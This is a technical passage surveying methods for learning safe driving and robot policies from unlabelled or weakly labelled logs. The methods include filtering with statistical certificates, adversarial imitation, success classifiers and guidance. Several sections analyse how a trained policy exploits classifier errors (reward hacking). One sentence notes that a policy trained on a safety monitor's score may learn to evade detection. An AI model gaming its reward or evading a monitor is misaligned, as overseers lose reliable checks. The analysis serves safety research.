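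Burnwal and colleagues justify large bags with a theorem that a bad bag scores higher than a mixed one whenever the mixed one contains a good trajectory. The theorem assumes that all bad trajectories have similar costs. Suppose instead that bad trajectories cost 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 30, and good ones cost 10. One good trajectory in a bag of 128 lowers the average by only 0.7, while the averages of two entirely bad bags typically differ by several points. But if 10% of the log is good, the expected average falls by 9, which is easy to detect at that bag size. Large bags therefore help mainly by making the averages less noisy. This differs from the depot example, in which a single item decides the label.

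The experiments covered six DSRL tasks, each with 50 bad and 200 mixed trajectories from which all rewards and costs had been removed. The bad trajectories came from the quarter with the highest costs and had high returns. The table gives each policy's average cost minus that of a reference policy. The reference policy was trained on the true rewards and costs with COptiDICE, an offline learning method with a cost constraint. The ranking method learns a reward that ranks mixed trajectories above bad ones and uses it to weight individual steps.

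| Task | Clone of mixed log | DWBC variant | Ranking method | SafeMIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 14.7 | 18.9 | 9.3 | 1.2 |
| Swimmer | 89.8 | 118.4 | 60.4 | 10.2 |
| Ant | 38.5 | 44.6 | 25.7 | 0.9 |
| PointCircle2 | 83.4 | 84.7 | 4.8 | 39.2 |
| PointGoal1 | 10.3 | 15.1 | 11.0 | 5.6 |
| PointButton1 | −10.7 | −15.4 | −15.1 | −10.3 |

SafeMIL had the lowest cost on four of the six tasks, and its reward was close to or above the reference policy's. The DWBC variant had a higher cost than plain cloning on five, although the margins of error mostly overlap. This is weak evidence against DWBC itself, because the original method learns from good examples.

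A small difference from the reference doesn't show that a policy is safe. On PointButton1, even the plain clone had a lower safety cost than the reference. When Haroon and Fleming trained COptiDICE on full datasets, it stayed within the cost limit on only two of 15 tasks.

*OSIL*, by the same three researchers, drops the bags and the weights. It trains a cost model to give a single short piece of a bad trajectory a higher cost than a single piece from the mixed log. A second loss trains the network to represent steps from the same piece similarly. Removing this loss raised the policy's cost on every task except Swimmer.

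The policy doesn't clone a reweighted log. It clones the whole log and pays a penalty for predicted future cost:

$$\min_\pi \ \mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi(a|s)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\hat c}(s,\pi(s))\big]$$

Here $Q_{\hat c}$ is a second network's estimate of the total cost that follows an action. This lets the policy move towards an action that no driver took in that state, which weighting can't do. The penalty's strength $\lambda$ adjusts automatically, to 2.7 times its base value if the policy's action has a predicted cost 1 higher than the recorded action's, and to 0.37 times if it is 1 lower.

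This loss has no reward term because *OSIL* assumes that the log consists of high-return trajectories. A theorem bounds how much return the policy can lose by departing from them, but the bound is loose. At a discount of 0.99 and a worst-case KL divergence of 0.01, it allows the return to fall by 20 times the largest advantage of any action.

On the same six tasks, *OSIL* reports safety nearly 2.8 times better than the best baseline's, but the baselines did not include SafeMIL. Replacing the learned costs with the true ones made little difference on the three running and swimming tasks and improved results on PointCircle2. On PointGoal1 and PointButton1, the learned costs produced safe but more conservative policies, which earned lower rewards than those trained with the true costs.

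The bad examples have to be bad in a similar way. When the bad set also included trajectories with low rewards, neither OSIL nor any baseline learned a safe policy on the two tasks tested. *OSIL* attributes this to the many ways of earning a low reward, such as standing still, circling or heading away from the goal, which 50 examples can't cover. There is a similar risk in TraC, where the undesirable set contains slow but safe drives as well as crashes, although TraC can draw examples from the whole log.

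### Selecting trajectories with a tested threshold

SafeMIL and OSIL give the company no way to tell how much bad behaviour remains in what the policy copies. Haroon and Fleming address this by filtering whole trajectories and testing the filter. They use two kinds of judgement: which of two short segments is safer, and whether a given episode exceeded its budget. The procedure has five steps:

1. Train a network $V(s)$ on 1,000 segment comparisons, so that the safer segment of each pair has the higher total value.
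2. Score each trajectory by the average of $V$ over its states.
3. Draw 200 trajectories at random and ask, for each one, whether it went over budget.
4. Use these answers to choose how far down the ranking the selection may go.
5. Clone the selected trajectories.

The comparisons constrain only sums of values. If two states always occur in the same segments, the network can raise the value of one and lower the other's by the same amount without changing its loss. The value of a single state is therefore unreliable, but an average over hundreds of states is much more reliable. On pairs from the safest and riskiest quarters of the data, the network picked the safer segment 80% to 100% of the time, depending on the task.

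The fourth step starts with the 15% of trajectories with the highest scores and tests whether more than 25% of them could be unsafe. If the answers make that unlikely enough, it tests the top 20%, then the top 25%, and so on up to 70%. It stops at the first failure and returns the last selection that passed. Haroon and Fleming call the 25% limit α and set the permitted chance of error, δ, at 0.1.

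Suppose the log has 1,000 drives. The top 15% is 150 drives, and 30 of the 200 labelled drives happen to be among them. Four of these 30 were over budget. A selection of 150 breaks the 25% limit if it contains at least 38 unsafe drives. If it contained exactly 38, the chance of finding four or fewer in a random 30 would be

$$\sum_{k=0}^{4} \frac{\binom{38}{k}\binom{112}{30-k}}{\binom{150}{30}} \approx 0.068$$

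This is below 0.1, so the selection passes. The next two tests might go as follows:

| Selection | Drives | Labelled | Unsafe among labelled | Chance if just over the limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 15% | 150 | 30 | 4 | 0.068 | pass |
| Top 20% | 200 | 40 | 6 | 0.063 | pass |
| Top 25% | 250 | 50 | 10 | 0.22 | fail |

The policy would therefore clone the top 20%. If five of the first 30 drives had been unsafe, the chance would have been 0.16 and the procedure would have certified nothing, even though only 17% of those drives were unsafe. The test is strict with so few labels, and a selection of 150 drives in which only 10% are unsafe would still fail about 15% of the time. When the procedure certifies nothing, it returns a cautious selection marked as uncertified. The size of that selection is a low estimate of the share of safe drives in the whole log.

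Running up to 12 tests would normally raise the chance of a false pass, but the fixed order prevents this. To certify any selection with too many unsafe drives, the procedure must first pass the earliest such selection in the sequence, and the chance of that is at most 10%.

The guarantee limits how often the procedure issues a wrong certificate, but it doesn't limit the fraction of issued certificates that are wrong. On PointGoal2, even the best selection had too many unsafe trajectories, so any certificate was wrong. About 5% of random draws of 200 labels still produced one, which is within the 10% guarantee. Haroon and Fleming therefore estimate the certification rate from the same 200 labels and recommend reading it alongside the certificate. On PointGoal1, where 12% of the trajectories in the purest selection were unsafe, 200 labels produced a certificate 65% of the time, and raising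 that to 90% would take about 360 labels.

### The guarantee covers the data

Haroon and Fleming tested the method on 15 DSRL tasks, five with a speed limit and ten with hazards to avoid. They used one budget per task, either 20 or 25.

| Method | Safety information | Tasks within budget (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| Clone of safe trajectories | a label on every trajectory | 12 |
| Tested filter | 1,000 comparisons and 200 labels | 12 |
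| Filter trained on the labels alone | 200 labels | 11 |
| CDT | the cost of every step | 5 |
| Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL) | the same comparisons | 4 |
| Clone of safe segments | a label on every segment | 2 |
| Clone of a random selection | none | 1 |

The tested filter thus needed far fewer labels to do as well as a policy cloned from all the safe trajectories. The comparison did not include TraC. In tests by Gong and colleagues, TraC stayed within budget on 13 of these 15 tasks, but those tests averaged results over three budgets and used the cost of every trajectory.

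The filter issued a certificate on only four of the 15 tasks, so eight of its 12 successes had no guarantee. One reason is that a trajectory with a cost of 26 against a budget of 25 counts as fully unsafe, although copying it does little harm.

Even a valid certificate applies only to the training set, not to the policy trained on it. On Swimmer, 14.5% of the selected trajectories were unsafe, well under the limit of 25%, yet the clone's average cost was 59 against a budget of 20. A clone trained only on the safe Swimmer trajectories also exceeded the budget, with an average cost of 37. No test on the data can detect the distribution shift that a clone's own errors cause. Across 235 selections and their clones, the share of unsafe trajectories in the selection explained 41% of the within-task variation in the clone's cost.

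Running the policies gives more direct evidence but requires the new driving that the company wanted to avoid. Haroon and Fleming ran them in the simulator and estimated the probability that an episode exceeds its budget as 22% for the tested filter, 24% for the clone of all safe trajectories and 63% for a clone of all the data.

The labels matter more than the comparisons. A filter trained on the 200 labels alone came within one task of the full method, and with between 50 and 400 labels it was safe on 11 to 13 tasks. The main benefit of the comparisons is that they leave all 200 labels free for the test. Comparisons can rank trajectories but don't show where acceptable behaviour ends. When Haroon and Fleming set the cut-off using further comparisons instead of the labels, the filter was safe on only four tasks.

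CPL, which uses the policy itself for scoring, as TraC does, learned from the same 1,000 comparisons as the tested filter. It was safe on four tasks, while the filter was safe on 12. Haroon and Fleming conclude that the same information works for selecting data but fails for training a policy directly. But the filter also had 200 labels, and without them it did no better than CPL, so the experiment doesn't show that a separate scorer is better than a policy-based score.

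A selection can also serve as training data for other learners. On the four certified tasks, CDT stayed within budget in all 36 runs on certified selections. On CarGoal1, where the budget was 25, training on the selection instead of the full data reduced CDT's cost from 36.9 to 6.8. It also reduced the reward from 26.1 to 7.5, because the filter does not use reward. CPL stayed within budget in 28 of its 36 runs. All eight failures were on Walker2d, where its cost was already close to the budget when it was trained on the full data.

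When the limit on unsafe trajectories rose to 40%, plain cloning was safe on 22 of 24 selections, CPL on 17 and CDT on 14. Cloning averages over the selection, so a minority of unsafe trajectories has limited influence. CDT aims for high returns, which unsafe trajectories often have.

The simulator's cost function, not a person, provided all the comparisons and labels in these experiments. Haroon and Fleming added artificial noise, which made the selections less pure but did not produce false certificates.

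### Whole trajectories or single steps

Haroon and Fleming also used the learned value to weight single steps, and they argue that this fails even when the values are exact. Each step had the weight $e^{A/\beta}$, where $A$ is the action's advantage according to the value. They tried this on nine of the tasks with several sources of value:

| What the policy clones | Source of the scores | Tasks within budget (of 9) |
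|---|---|---|
| Weighted steps | exact cost of each step | 2 |
| Weighted steps | exact discounted future cost | 1 |
| Weighted steps | a model of future cost that scores each action | 5 |
| Weighted steps | value learned from comparisons | 7 |
| Selected trajectories | the same kind of value, plus 200 labels | 8 |

Using the exact cost of each step gave HalfCheetah, a running robot, an average cost of 235 against a budget of 20, more than twice the cost from cloning the whole log. Using the learned value worked much better. Its estimates fall as a violation approaches, while the exact cost stays at zero until the violation happens.

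Policies trained with the learned value were safe on almost as many tasks when it weighted steps as when it selected trajectories, but weighting earned much less reward. Weighting steps earned 544 on HalfCheetah and 76 on Hopper, while selecting trajectories earned 2,124 and 998. Much of the safety from weighting came from policies that did little.

Weighting steps can sometimes keep the cost within budget. Haroon and Fleming had predicted in writing that no temperature would achieve this on CarGoal2, PointGoal1 or PointGoal2. They were right about CarGoal2 and PointGoal2, but on PointGoal1 sharper weights lowered the cost to 16.4, against a budget of 25, with a reward of 10.8. Selection had a lower cost on that task, 8.8, but also a lower reward, 7.5.

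A simple model shows how step weights can fail. A driver takes either a safe or a risky action at each of a corridor's 1,000 steps, and the budget is zero, so no risky action is allowed. One driver in five is always careful, and the others act safely 70% of the time, so 76% of all recorded actions are safe. If safe actions are weighted 20 times as heavily as risky ones, the cloned policy acts safely 98.4% of the time, but its chance of finishing all 1,000 steps without a risky action is less than one in a million. Raising that chance to 90% would require a weight ratio of about 3,000, and the required ratio grows with the length of the corridor. A filter that keeps only the drives with no risky actions produces a policy that never takes one.

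The corridor example rules out only step weights with a limited range. DWBC's ideal weight would be zero for every risky action here, because careful drivers never take one, so the clone would be perfectly safe. This weight works in the example because it reflects the outcome of the whole drive, even though it applies to a single step.

Such weights are hard to estimate in practice because a single step gives little information about the drive it came from. If the noise in each step's score is five times the gap between safe and unsafe drives, averaging over 200 steps would reduce the noise to about a third of the gap, provided the errors were independent. Errors at neighbouring steps are correlated, so the real gain is smaller, but it is still a reason to score whole trajectories.

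Burnwal and colleagues, however, found that trajectory weights and step weights of $1-\hat c(s,a)$ gave SafeMIL similar costs and rewards on Swimmer and PointGoal1. Step weights did slightly better on Swimmer, and trajectory weights on PointGoal1. But SafeMIL trains on pieces of five or ten steps, so its trajectory weights may cover only those pieces, which would make the two schemes much alike.

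The poor result for safe segments, two tasks out of 15, matters for how to label data. The labels were exact, but each covered only the segment's own cost. If a car speeds towards a junction and crashes, the segment just before the crash has no cost, so the policy copies the speeding. Labelling every segment by its whole trajectory avoids this, but it also rejects a lot of ordinary driving from drives that ended badly. These results suggest that, for a policy that only clones, rejecting too much data does less harm than rejecting too little.

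## Separate classifiers used as a reward signal

A classifier can also supply the reward for ordinary reinforcement learning. The policy drives, the classifier scores what it did, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Unlike a filter, which can only choose among logged drives, this approach lets the policy discover manoeuvres that no recorded driver tried. However, the policy can also reach situations that the classifier's training data didn't cover, where the scores may be wrong. OSIL uses a learned cost in a similar way but keeps the policy close to the logged behaviour. Most other methods of this kind let the policy act while it learns, so they need a simulator or a machine that can fail safely.

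### A discriminator retrained on the policy's episodes

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, introduced a design known as GAIL, which many later methods share. It starts from a set of expert trajectories and a discriminator $D(s,a)$, which estimates the probability that a step comes from the expert rather than from the policy. Training repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy and record its trajectories.
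2. Update the discriminator to separate these steps from the expert's.
3. Give each of the policy's steps the reward $-\log(1-D(s,a))$.
4. Change the policy slightly, so that it earns more of this reward.

Ho and Ermon define $D$ the other way round, as the probability that a step comes from the policy, and train the policy to minimise $\log D$, which amounts to the same thing.

For a fixed policy, the best discriminator is

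$$D^*(s,a) = \frac{\rho_E(s,a)}{\rho_E(s,a)+\rho_\pi(s,a)}$$

where $\rho_E$ and $\rho_\pi$ are the *occupancy measures* of the expert and the policy, meaning how often each one visits a state and takes an action there. If tailgating makes up 2% of the expert's steps and 20% of the policy's, $D$ is 0.09 and the reward is 0.10. If slowing down before a bend makes up 2% of the expert's steps and 0.5% of the policy's, $D$ is 0.8 and the reward is 1.61. The reward is therefore highest for whatever the policy does too rarely. Once the two occupancy measures match, $D$ is 0.5 everywhere and the policy has nothing left to correct.

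The policy gets feedback in the states it reaches through its own mistakes, which a cloned policy does not. If a car drifts towards the verge, for example, its reward falls. Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. On a humanoid robot, cloning never exceeded 60% of the expert's performance, while GAIL matched the expert with every amount of data they tried. Cloning needed less expert data than GAIL on one task, in which an arm reaches for a target.

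GAIL can learn from as few as 200 expert steps, but its policy may take up to 25 million steps of its own during training, according to *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018). At ten decisions a second, that is 29 days of non-stop driving. The paper's method, DAC, reuses steps from earlier rounds and needs about a tenth as many new steps on average.

Ho and Ermon expected that starting from a cloned policy would speed up learning considerably. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, trained more than 500,000 agents to compare design choices and found that starting this way helped very little on most tasks. The cloned policy got worse almost at once, because the discriminator began with random parameters and its first rewards were meaningless. On most BulletGym tasks, by contrast, TraC succeeded only when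 it started from a cloned policy.

GAIL also leaves nothing behind that could train a second policy, since a discriminator that outputs 0.5 everywhere is useless as a reward. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, addressed this with AIRL, which builds the discriminator around a learned function $f$:

$$D(s,a) = \frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)}+\pi(a|s)} \qquad\qquad \log D - \log(1-D) = f(s,a) - \log\pi(a|s)$$

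The expression on the right is the reward. It contains the policy's log-probability, as TraC's score does, but with a minus sign. At the end of training, $f$ equals the advantage of the optimal policy, so higher values still indicate better actions.

An advantage depends on how the environment responds to actions, so an advantage learned on one car may be wrong for a car with different brakes. Fu and colleagues therefore split $f$ into a reward $g(s)$ and a correction $\gamma h(s') - h(s)$, where $s'$ is the next state. If the environment is deterministic and the true reward depends only on the state, $g$ recovers that reward up to a constant. They report that AIRL performed about as well as GAIL in ordinary imitation and far better when the environment changed. However, Orsini and colleagues found that including the policy's log-probability in the discriminator, as AIRL does, significantly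 hurt imitation.

An earlier form of the same idea scored whole trajectories, and Fu and colleagues found that it learned very poorly because its estimates were too noisy. Haroon and Fleming found the reverse for filters. A filter is only used to choose which drives to keep, whereas a reward also has to guide the choice of each action, and a single score for 200 actions gives little indication of which ones were responsible for it.

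The positive examples can come from the agent itself instead of an expert. *Generative Adversarial Self-Imitation Learning* (2018) uses the agent's own best trajectories so far and adds the discriminator's score to the task reward as a bonus. The bonus is most useful when the task reward arrives late, because it gives feedback at every step.

### How the sign of the reward affects episode length

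Researchers have used three main formulas to turn $D$ into a reward:

| $D$ | $-\log(1-D)$ | $\log D$ | $\log D - \log(1-D)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | −2.30 | −2.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2.30 | −0.11 | 2.20 |

The third is the *logit*, the score that a sigmoid turns back into $D$. All three formulas rank single steps in the same order, but $-\log(1-D)$ barely distinguishes bad steps from terrible ones, and $\log D$ barely distinguishes good steps from excellent ones. Their difference in sign matters more. An episode normally earns no further reward after it ends, so a reward that is always positive favors prolonging the episode, while one that is always negative favors ending it.

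Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate the first problem with two states and a goal. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. Another policy goes from state 1 to state 2, back to state 1, to state 2 again and then to the goal. The best discriminator gives the move from 1 to 2 a $D$ of 1/2, the move to the goal 2/3, and the backward move 0. With $-\log(1-D)$ as the reward, natural logarithms and $\gamma = 0.99$, the expert's route earns 1.78 and the detour earns 2.44. The detour earns more because the backward move earns zero rather than a negative reward, and it lets the policy collect the reward for moving from 1 to 2 twice. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) points out that GAIL does not guarantee that the expert's trajectories are the best under the discriminator's reward.

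With $\log D$, the backward move would be heavily penalised, but every reward is negative, so the policy may learn to end the episode as soon as possible. If $D$ is 0.5 at every step, a very long drive has a discounted total of −69, while a drive that ends in a crash on the first step has a total of −0.69. The logit can be positive or negative, but early in training the discriminator easily recognises the policy's steps, so most rewards are negative and the same problem can appear.

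These biases can also make a method look better than it is. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5 for every step and trained a one-legged hopping robot on the resulting constant reward. Without any demonstrations, the robot reached about a third of the expert's score and outperformed behaviour cloning. The episode ends when the robot falls, so it collects more reward the longer it keeps hopping.

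They correct this by treating the end of an episode as a state, which the discriminator scores like any other. If the expert's episodes end at the goal, reaching the end then earns its own reward. On two tasks with a robot arm, $-\log(1-D)$ failed completely without this correction despite 600 human demonstrations, while DAC learned quickly. Orsini and colleagues confirmed the effect on tasks where longer episodes go with better behaviour. There, $-\log(1-D)$ was far ahead without the correction, but its lead disappeared when the correction was added. With the correction, the logit worked best for demonstrations from trained agents, and $-\log(1-D)$ worked best for human demonstrations.

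### Examples of success instead of demonstrations

Users may not know how to do a task well enough to demonstrate it, but they can often show the result more easily, for example with photographs of correctly parked cars. The obvious approach is to train a classifier to distinguish these success states from other states, then freeze it and use it as the reward. Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018) warn in *Variational Inverse Control with Events* that it is unclear which negative examples to use and that a policy can learn to exploit the classifier.

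In their method, VICE, the negatives are states the policy has just visited. Each round runs the policy to collect these states, trains the classifier to separate them from the success states, and then trains the policy on the new scores. The classifier has the same form as AIRL's, with $e^f$ replaced by a model of the success states, and the reward is again the logit.

VICE also lets the user say when success should occur. Let $p_t$ be the probability that the desired event happens at step $t$, and $\hat Q_t$ the log-probability that the rest of the episode meets the requirement. Two of the options are

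$$\text{ALL:}\quad \hat Q_t = \log p_t + \hat Q_{t+1} \qquad\qquad \text{ANY:}\quad \hat Q_t = \log\big(p_t + (1-p_t)\,e^{\hat Q_{t+1}}\big)$$

ALL requires the event to happen at every step, which suits a requirement such as not colliding. ANY requires it to happen at least once, which suits reaching a destination. Suppose one policy has a success probability of 0.5 at each of three steps, and another has probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9. The first policy is better under ALL (0.125 versus 0.009), but the second is better under ANY (0.919 versus 0.875). When a simulated arm threw a block at a target, the ANY policy brought the block to within 0.25 of the target on average and the ALL policy to within 0.36, although the margins of error overlap.

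The next table gives the final distance to the goal for a point moving through a maze, a four-legged robot walking to a spot 3 metres away, and an arm pushing an object. The frozen classifier's negative examples came from a random policy. The last column shows results for a policy that received a true reward of 1 inside the goal region and 0 elsewhere.

| Task (ALL) | Success examples | Frozen classifier | VICE | True reward |
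|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Four-legged robot | 500 | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Pushing arm | 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

With the frozen classifier, the walking robot covered almost none of the distance to the goal. Under ANY, it ended 3.93 metres from the goal, further away than it started. VICE outperformed the true reward on two tasks. A true reward that is 0 everywhere outside the goal doesn't indicate which way to go, while the learned score rises as the robot gets closer. VICE and the frozen classifier differ in the form of the classifier as well as in the negatives, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of fresh negatives.

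### Predicting future success directly

In GAIL and VICE, the classifier judges the present step, and a reinforcement learning algorithm works out which actions lead to high scores later. Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov (2021), in *Replacing Rewards with Examples*, merge the two jobs. Their classifier $C(s,a)$ estimates whether the policy will succeed in the future, and the policy simply chooses actions that raise $C$. They call the method recursive classification of examples (RCE), because the labels come partly from the classifier's own predictions:

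- A success example gets the label 1 and the weight $1-\gamma$.
- Any other recorded step gets the label $\gamma w/(1+\gamma w)$ and the weight $1+\gamma w$, where $w = C(s',a')/(1-C(s',a'))$ is the predicted odds at the next step.

If the next step has a $C$ of 0.2, for example, $w$ is 0.25 and the label for the current step is 0.198 at $\gamma = 0.99$. Success thus spreads backwards from the examples, one step at a time. The best classifier satisfies

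$$\frac{C(s,a)}{1-C(s,a)} = (1-\gamma)\,p(\text{success}\,|\,s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{C(s',a')}{1-C(s',a')}\right]$$

which is the standard equation for future reward, with the odds as the value and $(1-\gamma)\,p(\text{success}|s)$ as the reward. Because the odds equal a probability, the ideal $C$ never exceeds 0.5. A car that has parked correctly and stays there has odds of 1 and a $C$ of 0.5. A car that is certain to get there in 100 steps has odds of $0.99^{100}$, or 0.37, and a $C$ of 0.27.

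Success examples alone can't determine $p(\text{success}|s)$. If most of the photographs show cars in wide bays, the reason may be that wide bays make parking easier or that the photographer visited more of them. RCE normally assumes that the user visited states as often as they occur in the recorded steps. Eysenbach and colleagues give the example of a person who tidies things onto shelves at eye level, while the robot mostly works near the floor, so the robot would wrongly learn to favor high shelves. Eysenbach and colleagues also derive a version for the worst case, in which the policy should be able to reach many of the examples, not only the easiest.

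Eysenbach and colleagues tested RCE on seven simulated manipulation tasks with 200 success examples each. It did better than every baseline, including VICE and DAC. Only RCE learned to hammer a nail and to pick an object out of a bin, and the baselines made no progress on either task. RCE failed when the examples were full expert trajectories, presumably because those include many states in which the task is not yet done. They also report that the classifier's probabilities are poorly calibrated, so the policy can still exploit its errors by choosing actions it overrates, even without a separate reward model.

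### How a policy finds the classifier's errors

A classifier can look accurate on recorded data and still be a poor reward. Suppose it gives a high score to every good drive and, by mistake, to 1% of bad drives. If it were used to filter a log of 500 good and 500 bad drives, it would let through about 5 bad ones, so about 1% of the data the policy copies would be bad.

Suppose the same classifier is used to reward a half-trained policy that drives well once in 1,000 attempts. In 100,000 attempts, the policy produces 100 good drives and 99,900 bad ones, and 999 of the bad ones get a high score. Only 9% of the high-scoring drives are good. If training makes every high-scoring drive more likely by the same factor until the policy produces no others, the policy always gets a high score but drives badly 91% of the time. The classifier's false-positive rate on the policy's bad drives has risen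 from 1% to 100%, although the classifier has not changed.

Training may favor some high-scoring drives over others, which can make the problem worse. If a careful merge succeeds 95% of the time and the classifier wrongly gives driving along the hard shoulder a high score every time, the hard shoulder has the higher expected score. The policy can also produce drives unlike those in the recorded data, and the 1% figure doesn't measure errors on those drives.

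### Remedies and what they cost

*Fresh negatives*, as in GAIL and VICE, address this directly. If 91% of the policy's drives use the hard shoulder and none of the examples do, the next discriminator gives the hard shoulder a $D$ close to 0. However, this requires continual new driving, and the reward keeps changing. The policy's good drives also count as negatives, so the score for good driving falls towards 0.5 as the policy improves. More negatives won't help if the classifier's input is the same for the trick as for real success, for instance because a gripper hides the object from the camera.

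An *ensemble* trains several classifiers and uses the lowest of their scores. If each classifier wrongly accepts 1% of bad drives and their errors are independent, three classifiers will all accept only one bad drive in a million. But classifiers trained on the same data share many of their errors, and if half the errors are common to all of them, the ensemble will accept at least 0.5% of bad drives no matter how many classifiers it has. Each added classifier also takes more computation and makes the ensemble reject more good drives. If each one independently rejects 5% of good drives, five together reject 23%.

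With a *KL penalty* towards a reference policy, the best policy multiplies the reference probability of each behaviour by $e^{r/\alpha}$, up to a common factor, as in the derivation of TraC's score. Let a high score be worth 1 and a low score 0, and treat each drive as a single choice:

| | Good | Bad with a high score | Bad with a low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.1% | 1.0% | 98.9% |
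| Penalty with $\alpha = 0.2$ | 5.7% | 56.6% | 37.7% |
| Penalty close to zero | 9.1% | 90.9% | 0% |

The penalty limits how far the policy moves from the reference policy but still leaves about ten false successes for every real one. It works much better when the reference is competent. If the reference drives well one time in ten, good drives outnumber false successes by 11 to 1. The penalty also protects against tricks that the reference almost never performs, but it holds back good behaviors that are equally rare. GAIL's limit on the size of each policy update is weaker, because many small updates can add up to a large change.

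*Human checks* measure the error rate on the policy's current behaviour. If 91% of the high-scoring drives are bad, a reviewer who watches five of them will almost certainly notice. If 1% are bad, the reviewer must watch about 300 to have a 95% chance of seeing a bad one. The check has to be repeated as the policy changes. If the score comes from a safety monitor, training on it can make the monitor less effective, because the policy may learn to avoid detection instead of avoiding the unsafe behaviour.

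### Reward models for robots

Each classifier above learns a single task. Recent work in robotics instead adapts *vision-language models*, which take images and text, to judge many tasks from video and a written instruction. *RoboReward* (2026) introduces two such models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and a benchmark of real robot episodes with labels checked by people. The larger model had the best overall accuracy of the 22 models tested, ahead of much bigger general-purpose models.

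*RoboReward* also reports that more accurate reward models led to better policies in experiments on simulated and real robots. Accuracy on recorded episodes is therefore a useful guide for choosing between reward models, though it doesn't measure whether a model stays accurate once a policy has trained against it. The paper found that even small reward errors can noticeably affect the policy, and that the accuracy of leading general-purpose models varied widely between robots and scenes. Long tasks with several stages remain a problem for future work.

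*RoboJev* (2026) is closer to TraC's good-or-bad labels because it is an open model that learns from one success or failure label per trajectory. Its training freezes the image-processing part of an existing model, adjusts the language part, and uses a KL penalty to keep the model close to the original on some of the data. *RoboJev* reports how well the model detects success but doesn't use it to train a policy, so its value as a reward is still unknown. Other models in the survey *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) include Robometer, which learns from comparisons between trajectories, and RoVer, which checks a robot policy's actions while it runs.

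### Conditioning on a good-or-bad indicator

A policy can also learn from the score without receiving it as a reward. *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (2025), from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, describes a robot policy that takes camera images, an instruction and a marker for good or bad actions. Its training method, RECAP, has four steps:

1. Train a value function on the recorded trajectories and use it to estimate the advantage of each action.
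2. Mark an action as good if its advantage exceeds a threshold.
3. Train the policy by supervised learning to reproduce all the recorded actions, with the marker as an extra input.
4. Set the marker to "good" when the robot runs, collect new experience and repeat.

*ExToken* (2026) explains that this lets the policy learn from both demonstrations and its own mediocre attempts. Bad actions stay in the training data, but the policy learns to associate them with the other marker.

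By Bayes' rule, a policy that has learned the data perfectly satisfies

$$\pi(a|s,\text{good}) = \pi(a|s)\,\frac{p(\text{good}|s,a)}{p(\text{good}|s)}$$

Drivers in the data brake at the amber light half the time. If the marker is "good" for 90% of the cases where they brake and 10% of the cases where they drive on, it has the same effect as cloning with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and the policy brakes 90% of the time. The formula also limits how much the policy can exploit errors in the value function. If half the recorded actions in a state are marked "good", no action can become more than twice as likely as it was in the data, however much the value function overestimates its value.

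*Classifier-free guidance*, a technique from image generation, pushes the policy further in the same direction. It compares the policy's output with and without the marker and exaggerates the difference by a factor $\beta$:

$$\pi_\beta(a|s) \propto \pi(a|s)\left[\frac{\pi(a|s,\text{good})}{\pi(a|s)}\right]^{\beta}$$

At $\beta = 2$, the car brakes 98.8% of the time. *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator* (Frans, Park and colleagues, 2025) derives a direct link between this kind of guidance and policy improvement, and finds that stronger guidance reliably raised performance on offline tasks. The method can also work without a value function, for example by conditioning on a goal. *Policy Gradient Guidance Enables Test Time Control* (2025) applies the idea to standard reinforcement learning, so that a user can adjust the guidance strength after training.

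Strong guidance has the same weakness as the unbounded objective that TraC avoids. Suppose the policy's steering follows a bell curve centred on 0.4 without the marker and one of the same width centred on 0.5 with it. Guidance with weight $\beta$ moves the centre to $0.4 + 0.1\beta$, so at $\beta = 5$ the centre is 0.9, far beyond anything the good drivers did. *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* warns that high guidance weights can push actions to the extremes of their range and produce aggressive behaviour. RECAP therefore relies on adjusting the threshold for a good action, whereas earlier work fixed the threshold at zero and adjusted the guidance weight.

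Recorded data gives less protection against scoring errors after repeated rounds of training. In *ReGuide* (2026), guidance steers a robot policy as it acts, and the resulting episodes become training data for the next version. An action that was rare in the first log can become common after several rounds, so a scoring error that did little harm at first has more chances to grow.

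## How the method relates to pairwise preference learning

Gong and colleagues took TraC's score from research on human preferences, and they present this connection as theoretical support for the method. That research starts from pairwise preferences instead of trajectories sorted into good and bad.

Much of this work follows a procedure that Christiano and colleagues applied to simulated robots in 2017. People compare pairs of short clips, a network learns a reward function that fits their choices, and reinforcement learning trains a policy to maximize that reward. Chatbot developers later adopted the procedure, known as *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), having people compare two answers to the same prompt instead of two clips.

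### From comparisons to a reward

The *Bradley–Terry model*, published in 1952, connects choices to rewards. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains it in terms of hidden strengths. Item $i$ has a strength $p_i > 0$ and beats item $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as $e^{r_i}$ gives

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}} = \sigma(r_i - r_j)$$

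where $i \succ j$ means that the judge prefers $i$. A drive with a reward of 3 beats one with a reward of 2 in 73% of comparisons, and so does a drive with a reward of 103 against one with 102. Only the difference matters.

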